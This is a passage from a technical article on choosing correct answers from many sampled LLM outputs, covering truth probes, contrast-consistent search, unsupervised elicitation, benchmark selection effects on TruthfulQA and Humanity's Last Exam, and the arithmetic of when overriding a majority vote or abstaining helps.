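| Probe | 23.7% |
| Probe, with the correct answer added if missing | 32.0% |
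| Perfect selection | 44.3% |

The probe beat the majority answer for every model, but by an average of only 1.7 points. Gekhman and colleagues report that the probe's gain over the temperature-0 answer was statistically significant, but don't report a test against the majority answer.

On 55.7% of questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct, so no selection method could have found a correct answer. On another 20.6%, the probe chose a wrong answer even though the samples included a correct one.

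Adding the correct answer to every pool that lacked it raised the probe's accuracy by 8.3 points. Perfect selection from the original samples would have raised it by 20.6 points, so better selection could have helped more than better sampling alone. With a correct answer in every pool, the probe still chose a wrong one 68% of the time.

However, a probe may not be able to recover all of those 20.6 points. With 1,000 attempts, a model can produce a correct answer by luck, and its activations may then contain nothing that distinguishes that answer from the wrong guesses.

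The model also seemed to encode the correct answer to some questions that it almost never answered correctly. On 7.2% of questions, no sample was correct and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. A user could benefit from this only by getting the correct answer from another source, for example by adding another model's answers to the candidates and scoring them with the first model's probe.

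### Results on reasoning models

Xi and colleagues tested selection on two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, with 32 samples per question. They trained the probes on TriviaQA and used them on TriviaQA and three other sets of factual questions.

| Model and questions | Majority | Probe | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 77.1% | 77.8% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions | 30.6% | 31.5% | 44.7% |
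| Qwen3-14B, NQ-open | 49.2% | 45.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, SimpleQA | 7.7% | 7.4% | 24.6% |
| Ministral-3-8B, TriviaQA | 72.8% | 71.7% | 84.4% |
| Ministral-3-8B, EntityQuestions | 23.7% | 23.1% | 36.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B, NQ-open | 40.5% | 40.6% | 63.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B, SimpleQA | 7.8% | 7.2% | 26.2% |

The probe beat the majority in only three of the eight comparisons, and was about half a point worse on average. Choosing a correct answer whenever the samples contained one would have added at least 10 points in every comparison.

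The probe was much better at comparing questions than at comparing answers to the same question. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.948 across all samples but 0.743 among samples for the same question. Across all four question sets, the same-question AUROC was 0.650 for the probe and 0.637 for an answer's vote share. For Ministral-3-8B, vote share scored higher than the probe, with 0.669 compared to 0.637.

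A probe designed for selection might do better. Xi and colleagues read the activations just before the final answer, and their training data didn't pair right and wrong answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues also trained without such pairs but got better results by reading the activations at the answer itself, so the position may matter. The two studies also used different models, though, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. None of these selection tests used a model with more than 14 billion parameters.

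Weighting votes by the probe's scores may be safer than returning the top-scoring answer. Xi and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-14B to state the probe's scores as its own confidence. With 16 samples per TriviaQA question, a vote weighted by this confidence was right 79.1% of the time, compared with 78.6% for a plain vote and 77.8% for the single most confident answer. The difference between the weighted and plain votes was within the margin of error.

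Xi and colleagues also looked for confident misconceptions by asking Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe still gave that answer an average 67% probability of being correct, so a user relying on the probe would have had little warning of the error.

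## Whether a probe tracks truth or common belief

Xi and colleagues' probe rated repeated wrong answers as probably correct, possibly because it had learned to recognize what people commonly believe instead of what is true. Most true statements are also widely believed, so training labels often can't separate the two.

| Statement | True? | Widely believed? | Truth probe | Popularity probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
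| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes | High | High |
| Lyon is the capital of France | No | No | Low | Low |
| Cracking your knuckles causes arthritis | No | Yes | Low | High |
| A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there | Yes | No | High | Low |

Both probes fit the first two rows perfectly. Only the knuckles and Mercury statements show which kind of probe a researcher has built.

Including a few training statements on which truth and popularity disagree may not be enough. Suppose a probe can read popularity from a model's activations with 98% accuracy and truth with 90%, and the two disagree on 5% of the training statements. A pure popularity probe then matches the truth labels 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 93.2% of the time. That beats the truth probe's 90%, even though the popularity probe is right on only 2% of the statements where truth and popularity disagree. The truth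 probe fits better only if those statements make up more than about 8% of the data. A real regression would combine the two signals, but it would still favor the cleaner one.

A probe tested only on misconceptions, where the popular answer is always wrong, could instead do well by rejecting whatever sounds popular. Such a probe would fail on ordinary facts, so a convincing test needs questions about both misconceptions and ordinary facts.

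### Wrong answers that every sample repeats

Self-consistent errors are easier to collect than popular misconceptions, because finding them requires only model samples and correct answers. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took one answer from a model at temperature 0 and 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent only if all 16 responses meant the same thing.

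The low temperature makes this condition easier to meet. If a myth has a 70% probability at temperature 1, as in the one-token version of the knuckles example, it has about a 91% probability at temperature 0.5, and the chance that all 15 samples repeat it is nearly a quarter. So some of these errors probably come from questions where sampling at temperature 1 would produce the correct answer.

Tan and colleagues counted errors for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. All nine models date from 2024, so the trend may not extend to today's leading models.

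The researchers then tested how well different scores separate correct answers from each type of error. The table shows AUROC averaged over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, TriviaQA and the science test SciQ.

| Score | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
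| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same, with a second model's probe | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| The same, with a second model's probe | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's samples spread over different meanings. It is the sum of −p log p over groups of answers with the same meaning, where p is each group's share of the samples, and it is zero when all the samples agree. On self-consistent errors, its AUROC ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Some results fell below 0.5 partly because Tan and colleagues chose these errors for the agreement among their samples but didn't choose the correct answers that way, so the correct answers can have higher entropy than the errors.

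The probes did best, but each was trained on the type of error it later had to detect. A probe trained on an ordinary mixture of errors might be worse at catching the self-consistent ones.

To improve detection, Tan and colleagues gave the question and the first model's answer to a second model and trained another probe on the second model's activations. The combined error score is

(1 − λ) × (first model's probe) + λ × (second model's probe)

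where they chose λ, a weight between 0 and 1, on a separate set of questions. This raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors in all 16 comparisons, and the second model only has to read each answer once.

Most of the gain may come from using a better model to read the answers. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ questions, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself scored 0.825. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 when the two were combined. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best λ was 1, so the combined score ignored Qwen2.5-7B's activations. Probes on two 3-billion-parameter models each scored about 0.81, almost as high as the probe on Qwen2.5-7B. These probes therefore seem to rely mostly on knowledge that many models share, which could include misconceptions.

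Detecting a self-consistent error can help warn users when to look elsewhere, though it doesn't correct the error. A model can also repeat an error that isn't common among people, such as one about a Welsh town that few have heard of. Tan and colleagues name misconceptions in the training data as one possible cause of self-consistent errors but leave the question open.

### Using a probe on other kinds of question

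If a probe has found a general signal of truth, it should work on questions unlike those it was trained on. Orgad and colleagues tested this with ten datasets, including trivia, film roles, maths, pronouns and film reviews. They trained a probe on each and tested it on the others.

Most AUROC scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a general truth signal. The researchers took the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, which counts a reversed signal as a success. No probe can score below 0.5 on that measure, so even a useless one would usually score slightly above it.

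A much simpler score, the lowest token score within the exact answer, has an AUROC of 0.75 for Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA and needs no training. Probes trained on other datasets rarely beat it. So outside the task it was trained on, a probe may be little more useful than a measure of how likely the model was to write the answer, and a popular misconception is often a likely answer.

However, probes transferred better between datasets that need similar skills, such as recalling facts or applying common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several signals of truth for different skills. They suggest that training on more varied data could help, and that a specialized probe could still be valuable in a field such as medicine or law.

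Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that some of the trouble comes from assumptions researchers build into many probes: that truth and falsehood lie at opposite ends of one line, that the human labels match what the model has learned, and that the last token contains the signal. The assumption about labels matters most for misconceptions, because if the people who label the data believe a myth, the probe learns the myth as truth.

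One study tested 16 open models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements were about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model has no grounds to call true or false. Standard probes often confidently labeled these as true or false, and they did worse on subjects they hadn't been trained on. A new probe that read every token and allowed "neither" as an answer transferred better to new subjects.

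About half of the statements contained "not", as in "The city of Riga is not located in Estonia". This is a useful control because a probe that only detects which names often occur together would treat a statement and its negation alike.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also changed the models' activations along each probe's direction. They measured how much this affected the log-probability of the correct ending, compared with a random ending of the same length. The gap was 0.44 standard deviations for their probe and 0.16 for one that uses the difference between average activations for true and false statements.

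This control rules out a direction that merely makes every ending more or less likely, but it doesn't separate true endings from likely ones. After "The city of Riga is in", the ending "Latvia" is both true and likely, while a random ending is neither. A stricter test would use a likely but false ending, such as Amsterdam for the seat of the Dutch government.

### Contrast-consistent search

Another approach avoids labels, so nobody's mistaken labels can mislead the probe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, rely instead on a rule of logic, that a yes-or-no question can't have both answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, has four steps:

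1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word comes last.
4. Train a probe to give each version a probability of being true, using a loss that rewards consistency and confidence.

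If the probe gives the "Yes" version probability p₊ and the "No" version p₋, the loss for that question is

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to assign 50% to everything, so the second term penalizes the probe unless it gives one of the versions a low probability.

| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
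|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers, so the method doesn't identify which end of its scale means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the direction that gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, which requires labels, though they also describe how to choose without labels in principle. With this way of choosing by accuracy, a probe that perfectly tracked common belief would get a perfect score on a test made up only of misconceptions, because the researcher would reverse its answers.

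Across five older models and ten datasets, the method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on that model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

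The probe kept working when the output became less reliable, which is encouraging. But the prompt caused those wrong answers, whereas a popular misconception comes from the training data and so may affect the activations as well as the output.

### Why other features satisfy the same loss

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be so consistent, but popular belief is an obvious candidate. If 95% of people would answer "yes" and 5% "no", those shares add up to 1, and the loss is only 0.0025.

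Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe that tracks any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. The feature could be whether a claim is popular, or whether the question has an even number of letters. If h is 1 for questions with the feature and 0 for the rest, a probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h has a consistency term of [h − h]² = 0. Its confidence term is also zero, because one of the two probabilities is always zero.

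The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the method finds in practice. They randomly added "Banana" to half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the other half, then applied the method to the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%. Many had learned to detect the added word instead, and some did so perfectly.

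A second experiment comes closer to testing common belief. The prompt described a character, Alice, as an expert with whom everyone agreed, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a T5 model trained to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion more emphatically.

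Simpler methods made the same mistakes. One found the direction in which the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations vary most, and often agreed with contrast-consistent search. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, which may not be truth. They expect more sophisticated methods to have similar trouble separating a model's own knowledge from the views of a character it can simulate.

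### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, reply that logical consistency needs a second requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. It gives a set of labels the score

U = α × Σ log P(label i, given claim i and all the other labeled claims) − (number of contradictions)

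where α sets the balance between the two parts. The method starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label that the model finds most likely, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score and some that lower it, which helps it escape from a poor start. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

They tested this on TruthfulQA, asking Llama-3.1-70B to judge each listed answer as true or false.

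| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 92.0% |
| Fine-tuning on labels from internal coherence maximization | 90.9% |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's majority label from ten samples | 81.9% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 63.0% |

This seems to be strong evidence that a model can separate truth from popular belief without labels. Labels that marked every myth "true" could also be easy to predict from one another, because a model given several myths with that label can guess the label of the next. The result suggests that the truthful labels were easier for the model to predict from one another. The method also beat training on GPT-4o's majority labels by nine points, even though GPT-4o is a larger model whose training used human labels.

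But the TruthfulQA test gave away some of the answers. Wen and colleagues describe their consistency rule as "two different answers cannot both be true", but Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues reported in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026) that the rule used the correct labels. Two answers to the same question had to receive the same label if their correct labels matched, and opposite labels if they didn't.

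To see how much this could help, suppose a question has seven listed answers and the model independently judges each one correctly 70% of the time. The rule already determines which answers belong together, so the method only has to decide which group is true. If it follows the majority of the seven judgments, it labels all seven answers correctly 87% of the time, with no additional knowledge of the subject.

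The leak may not explain the whole result. Wen and colleagues found that removing the consistency rule made the TruthfulQA results only moderately worse. Llama's pre-training data may also have included the benchmark. Wen and colleagues reply that the model's accuracy was only about 60% before they applied the method, and that they had reformatted the questions.

Shrivastava and colleagues also found that much simpler methods achieve most of the gain. On sets of maths solutions, chatbot responses and TruthfulQA answers, putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53–93% of the gap between the untrained model and one prompted with many correct labels. These examples make the task clearer, though they can't teach the model which claims are true. Feeding the model's own predictions back as examples, while enforcing consistency, closed 83–100% of the gap.

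They also had trouble reproducing the original method. On the chatbot responses, the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to 46%, although the original researchers confirmed the settings. One of those researchers later added a note to the forum version of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, doubting that predicting labels from one another was essential to the result. In the discussion there, the same researcher described the most important test, a case where a model knows what people want to hear but believes something else.

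### Tests with a more prominent feature

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built tests closer to that case. They gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of maths solutions, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of them at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution mostly lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense lowered it by less than two, so the damage seems to depend on how prominent the distracting feature is to the model.

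Another test used political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. The two labels were unrelated, so a method couldn't get one right by detecting the other. With a prompt about whether the statements were accurate, nearly every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy. The exception was a group of methods that combined many directions in the activations. This approach helped with some distractions but wasn't reliable across the tests.

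Canavan and colleagues also trained a probe on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, hoping it would work on harder material. With Llama-3.1-70B, it separated safe computer commands from malicious ones with an AUROC of 0.87, but with the 8B model it reached only 0.67. Easy statements can be labeled reliably, but truth and common belief almost always agree on them, so training on them gives no reason to expect the probe to track truth when the two conflict.

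A probe that has learned to track common belief instead of truth still gives confident, consistent scores and does well on ordinary facts, so a user without labels may never notice the failure. Detecting it requires testing the probe on questions where the popular answer is known to be wrong, alongside questions where it is right.

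## Testing a method and deciding when to override the majority

Like probes, other selection rules need testing on both misconceptions and ordinary facts. Most researchers take their misconceptions from TruthfulQA, and how its questions were chosen affects what a good score means.

### How TruthfulQA works

Lin and colleagues wrote all 817 questions, in 38 categories such as health, law and superstitions. They began with questions that some people would answer falsely and tried them on the largest GPT-3 model, sampling several answers to each. They dropped the questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used this experience to write 380 more questions that they expected people and models to get wrong, and didn't test those on GPT-3.

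In the main format, the model writes an answer and a person judges it. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model could score 100% by always saying "No comment." For this reason, Lin and colleagues also recorded whether answers were informative. The best version of GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A person with internet access scored 94% and 87% on the same two measures. A selection rule that favours refusals could therefore raise the truthfulness score without recovering any correct answers.

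The multiple-choice formats avoid human grading, but some questions can be answered without knowing the subject. One asks what the song "Puff the Magic Dragon" is really about. Three of the options are smoking weed, smoking marijuana and drug use, and the fourth is the loss of innocence in children, so someone who has never heard the song can answer correctly by picking the odd one out. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's creators in January 2025, addresses this with a binary version that pairs one correct answer with one wrong answer of similar length and form.

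Nearly all models scored higher on the binary version than on the older one, which the creators took as a sign that models hadn't been using the shortcut. This is weak evidence, because guessing is also easier with two options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 80% with two options and 68% with five.

The binary version of TruthfulQA also has shortcuts. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small Qwen model on half of the questions, showing it the two answers but never the question. It picked the correct answer 83% of the time on the other half. A probe or selector trained on part of TruthfulQA could learn the same clues and seem to recognize truth, though an ordinary model doesn't necessarily use them.

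Developers may also have trained their models on TruthfulQA, which has been public since 2021, or on similar questions, and its creators say it may be a target for post-training. They found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model they tested, was probably close to human accuracy on the binary version, and that larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones. Wizwand's *Trustworthiness Evaluation on TruthfulQA* (2026) lists scores from 73% to 82% for five recent open models, with Qwen3-235B the highest.

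Small tests can give misleading scores for reasons unrelated to whether the answers are true. *TriEval* (2026) tested four models on 30 TruthfulQA questions, and Claude Haiku scored 0% because it wrote explanations instead of the single letter the program required. Mistral 7B scored 63%, but with so few questions the margin of error is about 17 points either way.

### Newer benchmarks

Several newer tests cover ordinary facts, where models still make many mistakes. On one of these, AA-Omniscience from the company Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 56% of questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 46%. Both models date from around the start of 2026, so today's leading models may do better.

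Tests of misconceptions are less common. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) states its finding in its title, so a list of human misconceptions may contain few questions on which a model's majority is wrong. The fact-checking company Lenz asked five systems, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, about claims recent enough that their verdicts shouldn't have been in the systems' training data.

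*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the newest relevant benchmark, tests consistency on easy tasks. It has 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions. Most require looking at an image, for example to count coffee mugs without steam. About 8% of the wrong responses resemble misconceptions, because the model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook answer to a familiar riddle whose details had changed.

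### Questions chosen because models fail

A test set made up of questions that models answered wrongly favours any rule that opposes the majority. For example, the reversed surprisingly popular rule was 80% accurate on the 35 yes-or-no questions that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues took from Humanity's Last Exam.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) confirms how its questions were selected. Contributors tested each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also tested text-only questions on o1-mini and o1-preview. A multiple-choice question qualified only if at most one of the models answered it correctly. A question requiring an exact answer, including the 35 yes-or-no questions, qualified only if all the models got it wrong.

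If six models guessed independently on a yes-or-no question, all six would be wrong only once in 64 times. The filter therefore strongly favours questions on which models lean towards the same wrong answer. It also favours questions with a mistaken answer key, because a correct answer to such a question is marked wrong. Phan and colleagues later used public error reports and audits to find these mistakes.

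When a question has two options, the opposite of a wrong answer is always right, so we can calculate the accuracy of reversed rules from the averages that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report. BoolQ is their set of ordinary factual questions.

| Rule | Humanity's Last Exam | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 19% | 74% |
| Surprisingly popular | 19% | 74% |
| Opposite of a single sample | 80% | 28% |
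| Opposite of the majority | 81% | 26% |
| Opposite of the surprisingly popular answer | 81% | 26% |

Reversing the surprisingly popular rule was no better than reversing a single sample, so the 80% isn't evidence that surprise contains useful information. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe the reversed rule as near chance on the other question sets, but their BoolQ figures imply 26% accuracy, far below chance. Across the 35 exam questions and 100 BoolQ questions combined, the majority answer would be right 59% of the time and the opposite answer 41%.

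Testing a method only on questions the model previously got wrong also makes a second attempt look like an improvement. Suppose a model is right half the time on each of 100 questions, and a researcher keeps the 50 or so that it got wrong on the first try. Asking again would raise accuracy on those questions from 0% to about 50%. Researchers should therefore compare a new method with fresh samples on the same questions, not with the answers used to select them.

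The opposite problem appears as models improve, because a model's successor may give mostly correct majority answers to the questions that the earlier model's majority got wrong. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of several test models failed in four attempts. A few months later, the top five models answered 96–98% of them correctly on a single attempt. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in one year.

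### Calculating the net change

Suppose the majority is correct on a share a of the questions. On another share r, the majority is wrong but the pool contains a correct answer that a selection rule could recover. On the rest, the pool contains no correct answer.

Let R be the recovery rate, measured here as the share of the recoverable questions that the rule gets right. Let B be the break rate, the share of correct majorities that it replaces with a wrong answer. The rule is then right on a(1 − B) + rR of the questions. Subtracting the majority's accuracy, a, gives

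net change = r × R − a × B

Replacing one wrong answer with another has no effect on accuracy, so it doesn't appear in the formula.

If the majority is right on 90% of questions, another 5% are recoverable, and the break rate is 5%, the rule loses 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5 points. To break even, it must recover 4.5/5 = 90% of the recoverable answers. With a recovery rate of 50%, which would be impressive for a misconception, accuracy falls by two points.

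The table shows the recovery rate needed to break even on three hypothetical sets of questions.

| Majority correct | Wrong but recoverable | Break rate 1% | Break rate 5% | Break rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 18% | 90% | Impossible |
| 70% | 20% | 3.5% | 17.5% | 35% |
| 20% | 60% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 3.3% |

A rule that wrongly overturns one correct majority in ten could appear to work very well on the last set but greatly reduce accuracy on the first. When majorities are usually right, lowering the break rate (the share of correct majorities overturned) by one point improves accuracy as much as raising the recovery rate (the share of wrong majorities corrected) by 18 points.

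The maximum possible size of r is worth checking before building a rule. Kelly and colleagues report how often at least one of four attempts is correct and how often all four are. The difference between these figures is an upper limit on r, because the majority must be correct when all four attempts are.

| Model | At least one of four correct | All four correct | Upper limit on r |
|---|---|---|---|
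| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9% | 97.5% | 0.4 points |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.0% | 93.8% | 3.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.2% | 87.8% | 6.4 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.6% | 52.6% | 31.0 points |

Perfect selection from four samples could add at most 0.4 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score on these tasks, because the model repeats most of its few remaining errors in every sample. Larger pools might contain more correct answers, and results on questions about misconceptions may differ from results on counting mugs, so users should repeat this check on their own questions.

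### Gains and losses in Goel's experiment

Goel reports the counts needed for both rates, which few papers do. The rule under test is his probability ratio for the listed TruthfulQA answers, and the baseline, the most probable answer, takes the place of a majority. These are the results for LLaMA-2 7B:

| | Ratio correct | Ratio wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer correct | 161 | 120 |
| Most probable answer wrong | 313 | 223 |

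Every question lists at least one correct answer, so all 536 wrong choices were recoverable. The method corrected 313 of them, a recovery rate of 58%, but it also changed 120 of the 281 correct choices to wrong ones, a break rate of 43%. The net gain in accuracy is (313 − 120)/817, or 23.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 19 to 28.

The method did beat this baseline, but the baseline was easy to beat. Choosing a listed answer at random would be right about 46% of the time, 12 points better than the baseline's 34%, so half of the gain required no information about the questions. As the earlier results showed, adjusting the baseline for length reduced the method's advantage to only four points.

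The ratio raised the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model's accuracy more on the 437 questions that Lin and colleagues filtered with GPT-3 than on the 380 others. Accuracy rose 26 points on the filtered questions, from 33% to 59%, and 13 points on the others, from 43% to 56%. For the two smaller LLaMA-2 models, the gains on the two groups differed by no more than two points.

The losses were concentrated in certain categories. With the 7B model, the ratio did better in 28 of the 38 categories, worse in seven and the same in three. In the Logical Falsehood category, which includes "Are all real numbers real numbers?", accuracy fell from 86% to 29%. Goel hadn't expected the method to help there, but counted the fall as a negative result.

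A break rate of 43% would do serious damage on ordinary questions. If the baseline were right 90% of the time and another 5% were recoverable, the same two rates would lower accuracy to about 54%. Goel pointed out that simply flipping answers can appear to work on a benchmark like TruthfulQA, so he also ran the two common-sense tests mentioned earlier, COPA (causes and effects) and StoryCloze (story endings).

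The 7B model's accuracy rose from 82% to 83% on COPA and from 77% to 82% on StoryCloze. Goel doesn't report gains and losses separately, but the formula limits what they could have been. Even if the ratio corrected every wrong answer, its break rate can't have been above 21% on COPA or 23% on StoryCloze. The 43% break rate therefore doesn't apply to these tests, and a user can't assume that rates from one set of questions will apply to another.

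These results are encouraging, but both tests offer only two options and neither includes factual questions, so we can't tell how often the ratio would reject "Paris" as the capital of France just because that answer is so predictable.

### A test protocol

The following steps guard against the problems above:

1. Choose misconceptions from surveys of what people get wrong, without checking which ones the model fails.
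2. Add ordinary questions on the same subjects, with similar wording and the same answer format.
3. Tune the rule on some subjects and test it on others.
4. Draw fresh samples and give every rule the same pool.
5. Compare the rule with all five baselines in the table below.
6. Count gains and losses separately for misconceptions and ordinary questions.
7. Calculate the net change for the mix of questions that users will actually ask, with a 95% interval.

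| Baseline | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Single sample | Whether voting helps at all |
| Majority | The accuracy to beat |
| Runner-up (the second most common answer) | How much a rule could gain just by opposing the majority |
| Inverted rule (the answer that the rule ranks last) | Whether the signal points towards the truth on each set |
| Perfect selection | The highest accuracy possible with this pool |

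If a rule beats the majority on misconceptions but does no better than always picking the runner-up, its signal may add nothing beyond disagreeing with the majority. When there are only two answers, picking the runner-up is the same as reversing the majority. If a rule works better on one question set and its inverse works better on another, as with surprise, a user would need to know which kind of question they have before choosing between them.

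Letting the model write its own answers removes the multiple-choice shortcuts but requires a reliable grader. Chandak and colleagues recommend giving a second model the reference answer and asking only whether the first model's answer matches it. On hard maths problems, they measured how well several graders agreed with a program that checks answers exactly, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A matching model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.98 as a matcher but only 0.72 when it judged answers without the reference. Multiple-choice scoring reached 0.26.

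Mistakes in the answer key can be as common as questions where the majority is wrong but the right answer can be recovered. An outside reviewer disagreed with Lin and colleagues on 7 of 100 TruthfulQA questions, though they suspect the reviewer was wrong on some of them. Someone should therefore check by hand every question on which the rule and the majority differ, without knowing which answer the rule chose.

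Comparing a rule with majority voting at equal compute matters because many rules need extra calls. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 25 votes and 25 predictions for the surprisingly popular rule, so the fair baseline is a majority of 50 votes. When a judge reads long solutions, counting tokens is fairer than counting calls.

The interval should come from the questions that the rule gains or loses, since the others cancel out. If those questions make up a share d of n questions and the net change is small, the 95% margin is approximately

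1.96 × √(d / n)

If a method changes whether the answer is correct on 5% of questions, measuring its effect on accuracy to within one percentage point requires about 1,900 questions. With 100 questions, the margin of error is more than four points, so the test can rule out a large drop in accuracy but can't detect a modest improvement.

Several versions of one question provide less information than the same number of separate questions. For the 12 best models, Kelly and colleagues found correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 between results within a family of four prompts. By the formula for correlated voters given earlier, their 544 prompts are equivalent to about 340 to 430 independent ones. To account for this, they calculate intervals by resampling whole families. A researcher who tests several wordings of the knuckle question should do the same.

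### When to abstain or look the answer up

Sometimes the best decision is to choose neither the majority nor its rival. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs c points and "I don't know" scores zero. An answer with probability p of being correct earns p − c(1 − p) on average, so answering is worthwhile only if

p > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct answer, the threshold is 50%. If the penalty is nine times the reward, as it might be for medical advice, the threshold is 90%. The Omniscience Index, which Artificial Analysis calculates from its factual test, follows the same principle. CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026* (2026) explains that the index rewards correct answers, penalizes wrong ones and does not penalize "I don't know".

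Accuracy alone can make abstaining look like a failure. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 declined about 13% of the questions in a Google benchmark. It was right on 55.7% of all questions and 64.3% of those it attempted. Guessing on the rest could only have raised its overall accuracy. But if a wrong answer lost as many points as a correct one gained, guessing would have raised its score only if more than half of the guesses were right.

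When a model repeats a popular misconception, its confidence may be well above any threshold. Phan and colleagues found that models often gave wrong answers with high confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, with calibration errors of 73–89%. Another selection effect explains part of this error. If a model is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and a researcher keeps only the failures, the model will look 90% confident and 0% accurate. But a user who asks one of those questions still gets no warning that the answer is wrong.

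A selection rule can flag majority answers that may be wrong even when it isn't accurate enough to replace them. In the earlier example, 90% of majorities are correct, 5% are recoverable, the break rate is 5% and the recovery rate is 50%. Overriding the majority whenever the rule disagrees corrects the answer on 2.5% of all questions and spoils it on 4.5%, a net loss of two points. If the user instead looks up the answers to the 7% of questions where they disagree, and the lookup is right 95% of the time, it gives correct answers on 6.65% of all questions. The majority is right on only 4.5%, so accuracy rises by about two points.

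In this example, the lookup has to be right more than 4.5/7 = 64% of the time to improve on the majority. It can also find the correct answer to some questions for which the pool contained none. The rule disagrees with the majority on only a small share of questions, so few extra lookups are needed.

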